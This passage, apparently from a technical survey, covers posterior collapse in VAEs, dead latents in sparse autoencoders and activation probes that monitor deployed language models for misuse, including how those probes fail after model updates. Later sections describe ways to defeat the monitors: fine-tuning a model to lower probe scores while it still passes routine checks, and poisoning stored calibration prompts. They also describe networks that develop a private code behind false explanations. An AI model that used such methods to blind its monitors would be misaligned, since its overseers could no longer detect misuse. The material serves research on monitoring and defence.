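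The first term rewards the decoder for predicting each word $x_t$ from the code and the preceding words $x_{<t}$. The second is a penalty, the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of codes for this sentence departs from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, the prior. If the two are identical for every sentence, the code contains no information. Averaged over all sentences, the penalty is

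$$I(x;z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $I(x;z)$ is the information the code carries about the sentence and $q(z)$ is the average distribution of codes. Each nat of information (a unit equal to about 1.44 bits) therefore costs at least one nat of penalty. If the decoder can already predict sentences as well as possible from the preceding words, a nat of information in the code saves at most one nat of prediction error. The code can then break even at best, and an empty code is optimal.

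Suppose that every sentence has 20 words and is about either pumps or heaters, with equal probability, and that any single word reveals which. Without a code, the decoder has to guess the topic on the first word, which adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to its loss. The topic adds nothing to the loss on later words. A code that gives the topic in advance removes those 0.69 nats but adds a penalty of the same size for the information it carries. Early in training, the code is noisy and the decoder hasn't learned to use it, so the penalty is larger than the reduction in loss, and training removes the information from the code. The decoder then has nothing to learn from the code, and the encoder gets almost no gradient towards putting the information back.

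Collapse can also happen without a strong decoder. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the code becomes empty when the noise variance assumed by the decoder exceeds the variance of the data in its most variable direction. In the simplest case, a linear VAE with one input of variance $v$ and a decoder noise variance of $\sigma^2$, the best code carries $\tfrac12\ln(v/\sigma^2)$ nats if $v$ is larger than $\sigma^2$, and nothing otherwise. With $v=1$, the code carries 1.15 nats at a noise variance of 0.1 and zero at 1. A signal that varies little can therefore disappear from the code even if an operator needs it.

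### Hiding words from the decoder

*Word dropout* weakens the decoder's other source of information, the preceding words. During training, Bowman and colleagues replaced a random fraction of these words with a generic placeholder. In the example of pumps and heaters, hiding half of the preceding words raises the expected loss due to guessing the topic from 0.69 to 1.39 nats, because the decoder sometimes has to guess more than once. Using the code still adds 0.69 nats, so it now reduces the total loss. If all the preceding words are hidden, the decoder has to guess the topic 20 times, which adds 13.9 nats.

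On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, the code carried 2 nats with an ordinary decoder. The VAE's loss was at most 101 nats per sentence, compared with 100 for a language model that had no code. Bowman and colleagues considered only models whose code carried some information, so even 2 nats is a favourable result. When they hid every preceding word from the decoder, the code carried 15 nats and lowered the loss from 135 to 125, which was still far worse than the ordinary language model's 100.

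They also tried intermediate dropout rates on sentences from books. The more words they hid, the more information the code carried and the worse the model fitted the data overall. Ordinary dropout on the word inputs didn't help the decoder learn to use the code.

*Autoregressivity in the Latent Space of a GP-VAE Language Model* (2025) removes the competing path. Its decoder produces all the words in parallel, so any dependence of one word on another has to come through the latent codes. This ensures that the decoder uses the codes, but it also means the decoder can't read its own previous words.

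### Making information cheaper

Another approach is to reduce the penalty. In *KL annealing*, its weight starts at zero and rises gradually to one, so that the decoder can learn to use the code while the penalty is small. However, the final objective is unchanged and still rewards removing information from the code.

*Free bits* replaces the KL penalty with $\max(\mathrm{KL}, \lambda)$ throughout training. This term has no gradient below $\lambda$, so the encoder can store up to $\lambda$ nats without increasing the penalty. Anything beyond that is penalized in full.

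*A Surprisingly Effective Fix for Deep Latent Variable Modeling of Text* (Li, He and colleagues, 2019) compared these methods on the Penn Treebank using a 32-dimensional code. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each word, so lower is better. A dimension counts as active if its average value varies with the input by more than a small threshold.

| Training | Perplexity | KL (nats) | Active dimensions |
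| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model without a code | 100.47 | none | none |
| Plain VAE | 101.39 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Annealing | 101.40 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Cyclic annealing | 108.97 | 1.37 | 5 |
| 3 nats free for the whole code | 99.62 | 2.95 | 3 |
| 7 nats free for the whole code | 102.82 | 7.05 | 4 |
| 3 nats free, divided among dimensions | 100.50 | 2.96 | 32 |
| Pretrained encoder, annealing, 4 nats free | 96.17 | 4.99 | 32 |
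| Pretrained encoder, annealing, 8 nats free | 98.07 | 10.95 | 32 |

Annealing alone gave no benefit here. Cyclic annealing, which repeatedly lowers and raises the KL weight, kept a little information in the code but gave the worst perplexity. With free bits alone, the KL settled almost exactly at the allowance, and the larger allowance worsened perplexity.

Li and colleagues got their best results by first training the encoder and decoder to reconstruct sentences without any penalty, then keeping the encoder, resetting the decoder, and using free bits with annealing. With pretraining alone, the code stopped carrying information as soon as they applied the full penalty. *Finetuning Pretrained Transformers into Variational Autoencoders* (2021) likewise found a penalty-free first phase necessary, because in its preliminary experiments every training scheme without one ended in collapse.

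The combined method shows that a well-used code doesn't have to make a language model worse. But the plain VAE, whose code is empty, still has the best training bound, at 101.27 nats per sentence against 101.90 and 103.56 for the two pretrained versions (lower is better). The pretrained versions do better on perplexity because Li and colleagues estimated it from many samples of the code, which gets closer to the true probability of a sentence than the bound does. An engineer who selected a model by its training bound would therefore choose one with an empty code and worse predictions.

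Free bits are unsuitable if the penalty has another purpose. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) rejects them for a model that predicts one representation from another, because the penalty there limits how much the code reveals about the target and so keeps the code from becoming a shortcut to the answer. The paper's case against free bits is a structural argument, not an experimental result.

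### Predicting the words from the code

An auxiliary loss can give the encoder a gradient that the preceding words can't take away. Zhao, Zhao and Eskenazi (2017), in *Learning Discourse-level Diversity for Neural Dialog Models using Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, add a head that predicts which words occur in the sentence, without regard to order. Their *bag-of-words loss* is

$$-\sum_t \log f_{x_t}(z),$$

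where $f_w(z)$ is the probability that the head gives to word $w$. The head doesn't see the preceding words, so in a plain language model it can do better than guessing common words only by reading the code.

They also tested this loss on the Penn Treebank, but their perplexities cover only the reconstruction term. Reconstruction improves when the decoder receives more information about the sentence, so the penalty has to be added back for a fair comparison. The last column does this, assuming 22 words per sentence, the average derived from Li and colleagues' figures for the same dataset.

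| Training | Reconstruction perplexity | KL (nats) | Approximate total cost per sentence (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain VAE | 122.0 | 0.05 | 106 |
| Annealing | 111.5 | 2.02 | 106 |
| Bag-of-words loss | 97.72 | 7.41 | 108 |
| Both | 73.04 | 15.94 | 110 |

The auxiliary loss made the code carry information, and adding annealing strengthened this effect. The total loss rose by about 2 nats with the auxiliary loss alone and 5 with both, so the perplexities aren't evidence of a better language model. The true probabilities might still have improved, as they did with pretraining and free bits, but the paper doesn't estimate them. Annealing alone required early stopping, because the code lost its information again once the penalty reached full weight.

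In *Cyclical Annealing Schedule* (2019), the bag-of-words loss also increased the KL in a dialogue model. The paper argues that cyclic annealing makes the extra loss unnecessary, but Li and colleagues measured high perplexity for cyclic annealing, which gives reason to doubt this. *DialogVED* (2022), a pretrained dialogue model, uses the bag-of-words loss together with free bits.

Song, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*, propose a different auxiliary loss, called latent reconstruction, that doesn't require a particular network design. They tested it on images of handwriting, clothing and faces, so its effect on a decoder that can read preceding words is an open question.

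### A full code may hold the wrong information

In Li and colleagues' comparison, a 3-nat allowance produced 3 active dimensions when it applied to the whole code and 32 when it was divided among the dimensions. The KL was almost the same, so the second code used more dimensions to carry about the same amount of information. Neither the KL nor the number of active dimensions shows what that information is about.

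Bosc and Vincent (2020), in *Do sequence-to-sequence VAEs learn global features of sentences?*, compared a VAE's prediction error at each position in a sentence with that of an ordinary language model to find out what the latent code stored. With free bits, the VAE predicted better than the language model mainly in the first few words and near the end. An allowance of 8 nats cut the error at those positions by about half. The code was storing the opening words and the sentence length.

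As a check, Bosc and Vincent built VAEs whose code was the document's true topic or sentiment label. Ordinary VAEs reproduced the first word two to five times as often as these label-based ones. An operator reading an ordinary VAE's code would mostly learn things that become obvious as soon as the system starts writing. Letting the code store more information might leave room for the topic too, but Bosc and Vincent point out that this tends to make the model fit the data worse.

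They had more success with changes to the network itself. One variant gives the encoder the words without their order, so it should be unable to tell which came first. Another uses a decoder that predicts the same word distribution at every position, so the first word is no more useful to it than any other. These variants memorised less, and their codes predicted topic and sentiment better.

Bowman and colleagues also found that their codes mostly described the number of words and their parts of speech. Sentences with opposite sentiments, such as "the pain was unbearable" and "the thought made me smile", could have similar codes. A monitor that used these codes to detect distress could easily confuse the two.

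Training a new probe to predict the information an operator wants from the code is a more direct test than measuring the KL. Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the labels of Yelp reviews from the code, using 100 labelled examples. Accuracy was 58.9 per cent for a plain VAE, 73.3 per cent for free bits alone and 83.8 per cent for free bits with a pretrained encoder. An autoencoder with no penalty reached 78.4 per cent, so the unrestricted code did not give the most accurate predictions.

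The bag-of-words loss does not require the code to record word order, so the code may not distinguish "the pump failed before the alarm" from "the alarm failed before the pump." *Spherical Latent Spaces for Stable Variational Autoencoders* (2018) tests for this by training a small network to predict the code from the unordered words. If the network succeeds, the code holds little else. In the paper's model, the predicted and actual codes had an average cosine similarity of only 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match. This suggests that the code held more than the list of words, although a weak predictor could also give a low score.

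An engineer who knows what the code should contain can use that as the auxiliary target. Zhao and colleagues did this in a version of their dialogue model that predicts the type of reply, such as a statement or a brief acknowledgement, before writing it. The decoder receives the predicted type as input, and an observer can read it too. But the head that predicts the type also receives the conversation so far and could predict the type from that alone, so a low loss doesn't prove that the code contains it.

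### Dead latents in sparse autoencoders

*Sparse autoencoders* have a related problem. Researchers fit them to the activations of a finished language model to break the activations down into features that people can interpret. The autoencoder has a very large number of latents, but only a few are active at a time. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, compute

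$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}z + b,$$

where $x$ is the activation vector and TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero. A latent outside the top $k$ has no effect on the reconstruction $\hat x$, so it gets no gradient. If it stays outside for every input, it can remain unused for the rest of training. Gao and colleagues call a latent *dead* if it hasn't been active for 10 million tokens (words or parts of words).

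Their auxiliary loss gives these latents a separate job. It selects the dead latents with the largest values, typically 512 of them, and trains them to reconstruct the error that the live latents leave:

$$L = \|x-\hat x\|^2 + \alpha\,\|(x-\hat x) - W_{\text{dec}}z_{\text{dead}}\|^2,$$

with $\alpha$ usually set to 1/32. A dead latent that learns to explain part of this error can then start to win a place in the top $k$. The extra loss adds about 10 per cent to the computing cost.

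Without countermeasures, up to 90 per cent of latents died in Gao and colleagues' tests. With the auxiliary loss and an encoder initialised to match the decoder, only 7 per cent were dead in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first comes from a 2-million-latent autoencoder for GPT-2 small and the second from one for GPT-4. They also don't show how much of the improvement came from the loss. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) reports a cleaner comparison, in which the number of dead latents grew substantially during training without such a loss and stayed low with it.

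*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts the method to a system that selects latents across several layers of a model, by choosing the strongest dead latents from all layers combined. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) also uses the method, and at most 3 of its 16,384 latents were dead at any recorded point in training. That paper blocks the auxiliary gradient from the main reconstruction, so the live latents don't change to make the auxiliary objective easier to meet with the dead ones.

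The auxiliary loss is less reliable when very few latents may be active at once. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests sparse autoencoders on synthetic data, found that even with this loss, dead latents increased at about 15 active latents per input. Many of them still fired but extremely rarely, which the paper takes as a sign that training had settled on a poor solution. For one type of autoencoder, a version of the loss designed for it left fewer dead latents.

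A working latent may fire rarely because the event it detects is rare. If that event occurs at random, on average once in 20 million tokens, the latent has about a 61 per cent chance of not firing in any given 10 million tokens and being labelled dead. The auxiliary loss can then retrain it on whatever error is common at that point. An overseer looking for rare but serious behaviour may lose a useful latent this way, even as the share of live latents improves.

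### Live latents without a clear meaning

A live latent may still be hard to interpret. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a latent that was active on 99.3 per cent of samples, but whose written explanation predicted its activity with an F1 score of only 0.40. The auxiliary loss doesn't address this, since it trains dead latents to reduce the reconstruction error, whether or not people can interpret them.

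Gao and colleagues therefore tested the latents' content directly. For each of 61 classification tasks, such as identifying sentiment or language, they fitted a separate probe to each latent and recorded the best one. They also generated simple text patterns to explain when a latent fires, then checked how many of its activations each pattern caught and how often the pattern matched text where the latent was inactive. Checking only the first can be misleading, because a latent that fires on "don't stop" and "can't stop" seems well explained by the word "stop" even if most uses of that word leave it inactive.

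Finally, they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the 16-million-latent autoencoder's reconstruction. This reduced GPT-4's language modelling performance to the level expected of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute. A monitor that reads only the latents would therefore miss information that GPT-4 uses, even though 93 per cent of the latents are alive.

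## Monitor heads fitted to a finished model

The methods so far all change how the network trains. An engineer can instead fit a probe to a finished network's activations without changing its weights. AI companies already use such probes to detect misuse of deployed language models, because probes reuse activations the model already computes and so add almost no computation.

### Building a probe

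The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect examples and label them, for instance as harmful or benign requests.
2. Run the finished model on each example and record the activations at one or more layers.
3. Fit a small classifier that predicts the label from the activations, with no gradient into the model.
4. Score benign examples that the classifier hasn't seen, and set a threshold that only a chosen share of them, such as 1 per cent, reaches.

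Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained each of their probes on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful. They average the hidden state over the tokens of a prompt $x$ and standardise each component to get $z(x)$. The probe's score is

$$s(x) = w^\top z(x) + b,$$

where logistic regression supplies $w$ and $b$, and the probe flags the prompt if $s(x)$ reaches the threshold $T$. They tried every second layer and kept the one where probes best separated held-out examples.

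A threshold based on few examples is imprecise. With 1,000 benign prompts, a threshold set for a 1 per cent false-alarm rate lies near the tenth-highest score, so the true rate will typically differ from the target by about a third. With 5,000 prompts, the typical error falls to about a seventh.

Fitting a probe can't harm the model's performance, but the probe can only read information that training on the main objective left in the activations. On the finished tank controller, a probe for the level would work well, but a probe for the temperature might find nothing, and then neither more labels nor a better classifier would help.

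### Probes in production

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads every layer and scores the conversation as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

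A linear probe on all $L$ layers of a model with hidden size $d$ needs about $2Ld$ operations per token. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this at 377,000 operations for Gemma 3 27B, an open model. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, 21,000 times as many.

Training such a probe is hard because each label covers a whole conversation, but the probe has to score every token as it arrives. The same harmless opening can begin a harmful or a harmless conversation, so an ordinary loss would push its score towards 50 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to tokens with higher scores. They also average scores over 16 tokens, so one odd token is less likely to cause a false alarm.

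They tested the system for a month from December 2025 in a shadow deployment, where it ran on real traffic but could not act. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal. The system used about an eighth as much compute as their earlier two-stage system, which had no probe, and a fortieth as much as a single classifier reading every exchange.

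People paid to break the system with the probe found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the two-stage system without a probe. At the latter rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.7 on average, so finding one is weak evidence that the probe made the system more robust. The evidence that it saves compute is much stronger.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They found that probes trained on short prompts could fail almost completely on long ones. Their findings informed the probes Google now runs on its public Gemini models. The table compares several probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier. The disguised attacks are requests that another model rewrote as stories.

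| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long benign prompts | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
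| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

Averaging fails because it dilutes the signal, so that 100 harmful tokens in a prompt of 900,000 make up only one part in 9,000 of the average. Taking the highest running average fixes this but gives a long benign prompt many more chances to produce a high score. Training on long prompts works well but costs 22 times as much as training on short ones. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests gets most of the benefit when trained only on short prompts, by computing an attention-weighted average in each window of 10 tokens and taking the highest.

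The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. According to the paper, one of its probes outperforms all the language models, but that probe's error is 2.50 per cent, against 2.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The probes come close to the error of these models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the 8 per cent of prompts with the least certain scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either detector alone, though the error bars are wide.

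Neither system shows that probes can detect every attack. The selected Gemini probe missed more than 40% of the disguised requests, and Anthropic's probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than its separate classifiers did. Anthropic has still continued to use probes. *Section 3*, an outside summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists them among that model's safeguards against cyber misuse.

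### When the model changes under the probe

Companies often compress or fine-tune a model after fitting a probe to it. Suppose the tank controller has two hidden units, one holding the temperature and the other the level, and these two signals are independent with equal variance. The probe reads the first unit. Further training rotates the two signals by 60 degrees. The controller's output stays the same if its later layers compensate for the rotation, but the old probe now reads 0.5 times the temperature plus 0.87 times the level, so its correlation with the temperature drops from 1 to 0.5.

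This is called *drift*, and the temperature is still there in full, so a new probe would read it perfectly. In *erasure*, further training would instead have overwritten the first unit with a second copy of the level, so the temperature would be gone and no new probe could recover it. The old probe gives bad readings in both cases, and its output doesn't show which has happened.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often ordinary updates cause such failures in two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Three of the study's four monitors detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, and personal information, respectively. The fourth distinguishes requests the model should refuse from safe ones that only look dangerous. For each monitor, Duan used at most 1,000 examples and trained linear probes at six layers with five random subsets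 of the data.

Twelve updates followed. Five were forms of *quantisation*, which stores a model's weights, and sometimes its activations, at lower precision to save memory. Six used *LoRA*, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Three kept the addition separate, and the other three merged the same additions into the weights. The last update, QLoRA, fine-tuned a quantised model. Some quantised versions of Gemma weren't available, which left 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and subset.

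| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantisation (five forms) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation, unlike fine-tuning, is designed to keep the model's outputs the same, and it seems to leave most of the activations' geometry unchanged too. The difference between the two is large enough to trust, but the percentages for fine-tuning are less precise than one would expect from the number of combinations. The 720 results for separate LoRA come from only three fine-tuned versions of each model, and the merged versions repeat them.

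The monitor for personal information was the most fragile, with large drops in 57 per cent of combinations, compared with 36 per cent for harmful requests, 21 per cent for high-stakes situations and 8 per cent for refusal. It was also the weakest before any update, with a median AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.99 for refusal, so a smaller drop was enough to make it useless. One of the three fine-tuning datasets taught the models to remove personal information, which may have changed the features this monitor uses.

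Refusal monitors may not always be safe. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on just 256 examples of refusals, and standard probes lost 8.1 points on the test questions Duan used for the refusal monitor. The two studies used different fine-tuning data and different probes, and it isn't clear which difference matters. Bakker and Louizos also tested probes that use an activation's similarity to the activations of a set of reference examples. Under quantisation, these probes lost at most 0.4 points on average.

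### Predicting and repairing the failures

Duan also trained models to predict the change in AUC from information available before the update, such as the kind of update, the layer, and how far apart the probe's two classes lie. Duan then tested whether these models could rank the failures in cases they hadn't trained on. For an unfamiliar kind of update, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for a lookup table of average past changes. For an unfamiliar monitor it was 0.67 against 0.62, and for an unfamiliar model it was 0.67 against 0.64, a smaller improvement than Duan had required for success.

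Most of this accuracy came from simple facts about the update, monitor and layer. In a separate comparison, these facts alone gave a correlation of 0.67, and adding all the other predictors raised it to 0.70. Such predictions can help an engineer decide which probes to check first, but the study covered only two models, so they don't justify skipping the check.

To repair a probe without new labels, Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a map $A$ from the new activations $h'$ to the old ones $h$. The old probe then reads $Ah'$ instead of $h'$. In the controller with rotated signals, the map would rotate them back. This *realignment* needs the old model or activations saved from it.

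Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations, of which 111 needed repair. It succeeded in all 111, recovering at least half of the lost AUC or bringing it back above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but the typical repair went well beyond it. The monitors for personal information had an AUC of 0.855 before the update and lost 0.13 to 0.15 after it. Realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes much worse, so the success depended on real correspondence between the two models.

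### Same ranking, more false alarms

AUC measures only how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above benign ones. A deployed probe also has a fixed threshold, and an update can move the scores across it without changing their order.

Suppose benign scores have a mean of 0 and harmful scores a mean of 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The AUC is 0.92, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1 per cent of benign prompts and 37 per cent of harmful ones. If an update multiplies every score by 1.3 and adds 1, the order of the scores and the AUC stay the same, but the old threshold now flags 15 per cent of benign prompts and 84 per cent of harmful ones.

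Shire and Kim found the same pattern in 16 updates between publicly released models of up to 9 billion parameters. They froze each probe and its 1 per cent threshold, then compared the false-alarm rate before and after the update on 2,000 or 6,000 benign prompts. They tested two of the updates again on a second dataset, making 18 cases in all. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one. The AUC never changed by more than 0.006, and Duan's criteria would not have flagged any of the 18. The table shows six of the cases.

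| Update | False-alarm rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts flagged, before and after | AUC, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to its instruct version | 17.4 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B to its instruct version | 6.8 | 41%, 68% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to its instruct version | 1.6 | 37%, 43% | 0.909, 0.913 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 3.1 | 2.3 | 77%, 84% | 0.981, 0.981 |
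| OLMo-2 7B, preference training | 1.05 | 83%, 84% | 0.986, 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. (The ratio in the table is averaged over many random splits, so it differs slightly from the ratio of these two figures.) Users would soon complain about so many false alarms. The failure in the last row is more dangerous, because the probe missed almost two thirds of harmful prompts and an operator could easily mistake the lack of alarms for good behaviour.

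These counts probably overstate how often a deployed probe would fail. Eight of the ten increases come from nine cases that start from a base model. Most of those updates turn the base model into an assistant, and Shire and Kim fed the assistant raw text without its usual chat format. In the nine cases closer to routine updates of a deployed model, the rate doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. Reading the activations at the last token instead of averaging them over the user's message changed the outcome in three of those nine.

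Changes in the mean and spread of the benign scores account for most of the change in the false-alarm rate. Using only those two numbers, Shire and Kim reproduced the change to within a factor of 1.5 in 90 per cent of 63 combinations of update and layer. Among the 22 combinations where the rate had clearly moved, they came that close in 77 per cent, but in only 41 per cent when they ignored the spread.

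Even a small update to a model can make a probe much less reliable. After 25 steps of LoRA training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the false-alarm rate of a probe on Mistral-7B rose to 21 times its target at the worst layer. After 25 steps on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, it rose to 1.6 times its target. Longer training didn't make this worse, though each dataset had only one training run.

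### Finding the fault and choosing the remedy

After an update, the test that takes the least work is to run stored benign prompts through the new model and count how many the probe flags at the old threshold. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, this test identified 94 per cent of those where the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, while Duan's AUC criteria identified 2 per cent of them. It also cleared 89 per cent of the remaining combinations. The engineer should also measure the AUC on stored labelled examples, because running only benign prompts doesn't test whether the probe still detects harm.

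If the AUC has fallen, the next step is to fit a fresh probe to the new model's activations and compare its AUC with the old probe's AUC before the update. Duan did this in 42 combinations, and the fresh probes recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUC, so the cause was nearly always drift rather than erasure of the signal. But these monitors detect properties of the prompt, many of which a language model needs in order to respond. Erasure is more likely when further training makes a signal useless.

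A fresh probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. If the tank is warm whenever the inflow is high in the training examples, the probe may predict temperature from the inflow even after the controller has stopped representing temperature. The test examples should therefore include cases where the inflow is high but the tank is cool.

| Result after the update | Diagnosis | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
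| AUC holds, false-alarm rate has moved | shifted or stretched scores | recalibrate: reset the threshold on benign prompts |
| AUC has fallen, a fresh linear probe recovers it | drift | realign the activations or keep the fresh probe, then reset the threshold |
| A fresh linear probe fails, a larger decoder succeeds | stored but no longer linearly readable | use the larger decoder, or retrain the model with a linear head |
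| Both fail | probably erasure | retrain the model with a loss that preserves the signal, or go back to the old version |

In nine cases, Shire and Kim reset the threshold on 1,000 stored benign prompts, which brought the false-alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The reset doesn't restore lost detection. In the Mistral case with the 15 per cent false-alarm rate, the probe flagged 35 per cent of harmful prompts after the reset, compared with 40 per cent before the update.

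The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. A 1 per cent threshold on 1,000 prompts depends on the ten highest scores, so an attacker who adds ten high-scoring harmful prompts can push the threshold above the score of every benign prompt. When Shire and Kim did this, the probe caught less than 2 per cent of harmful prompts.

Realignment doesn't remove the need to reset the threshold. Shire and Kim tried realignment in 27 cases where the AUC was already fine. The false-alarm rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with a map fitted by ridge regression, and in 13 with a map restricted to rotations and reflections.

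An attacker who controls the update can weaken the probe without failing the checks on benign prompts or overall AUC. Shire and Kim fine-tuned models to lower the probe's scores for one category of harm at a time. For one of the three categories they targeted, the probe lost at least 10 points of detection in three of five training runs. In those runs, the false-alarm rate estimated from stored benign prompts stayed within its limit, and the AUC criteria were also met. Testing the probe on a small secret set of labelled harmful prompts, 47 to 99 per category, revealed the drop in all three runs. Shire and Kim designed that test after seeing the attack, and nobody has yet tried it against an attacker who knows about it.

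## Heads trained with the model so that chosen content stays readable

A probe fitted to a finished model can't recover content that training has discarded. If engineers know in advance what people will need to read, they can protect it during training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tests this on language models with a method called RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors). RECAP attaches *co-trained heads* to a hidden layer. The heads learn to predict content the engineer has chosen, called *designated content*, and their loss also changes the model.

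This is an auxiliary loss like those described earlier, but most of those aim to improve performance on the main task. Dingeto measured how readable the content becomes, what drawbacks this has, how long the readability lasts and whether it helps people catch false statements, all of which an overseer would want to know.

### Explanations that score well but are false

RECAP grew out of an audit of *natural-language autoencoders*, in which one network, the verbalizer, describes a model's activation in text and a second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from that text. Users tend to trust an explanation if the recovered activation is close to the original, but this measure doesn't penalise a false claim if correcting it would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

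Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in explanations from a published autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The original explanations scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and only about 2 per cent of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. The score was 0.75 after paraphrasing and 0.04 after masking the content words. It therefore mostly reflects the general subject of the text. The 2 per cent is a lower bound, because the test often misses information that the activation contains.

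Small models trained on synthetic stories failed differently: the verbalizer and reconstructor developed a private code during their joint training. For a story about Mia in a forest with a compass, the explanation put her at a market with a mirror, and the reconstruction depended on both false words. Such codes appeared in all five standard runs, and a reconstructor trained separately could make little use of them.

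Improving the verbalizer didn't solve the problem. When Dingeto rewarded it for claims that affected the reconstruction, the reward rose but the audit results didn't improve. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) extended these autoencoders to several layers and positions and reduced their false claims, although long training made some auditing results worse. No method of reading an activation can recover content it lacks, so RECAP changes the model itself.

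### The objective and its targets

RECAP trains the model's weights $\theta$ and the heads' weights $\phi$ together:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\; L_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + w\,L_{\text{head}}\big(h_\theta(x),\,y;\,\phi\big).$$

Here $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary language-modelling loss, $h_\theta(x)$ is the hidden state at the chosen layer, and $w$ is the weight of the auxiliary loss. The targets $y$ are facts from outside the model, such as where a story takes place.

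Dingeto also tried training the model to move its activations towards their own reconstructions. This method needs no outside facts, but it erased content. For example, if the tank controller's hidden state is (level, temperature) and a reader can recover only the level, the reconstruction is (level, 0). Its squared distance from the hidden state is then the temperature squared. The easiest way to reduce that distance is to shrink the temperature signal to zero, which makes the reconstruction perfect.

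In the experiments, newly fitted probes also lost accuracy, so the content was gone and had not just moved. Perplexity stayed the same, so the loss could not be detected from it. The paper reports this collapse at every strength of the pull from 0 to 10, but the lower end of that range is probably an error, since a pull of zero strength should not affect the model. An outside target prevents the collapse because shrinking the temperature signal would make the head's predictions worse.

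### A test with known answers

The synthetic stories allow an exact test because a template generates them from five facts: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto trained small language models on 120,000 such stories and read a middle layer after the first three facts had appeared but before the last two. The rest of the story mentions the name again but not the place or object, so with ordinary training the information about those two gradually fades from the layer.

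With RECAP at $w=0.3$, fresh probes read all the designated facts with 100 per cent accuracy in five runs, three on these stories and two on a second set about a marketplace. The language-modelling loss rose by 0.001 nats, a 0.1 per cent increase in perplexity. As expected, the heads couldn't predict the activity or the ending, because neither had appeared in the story yet.

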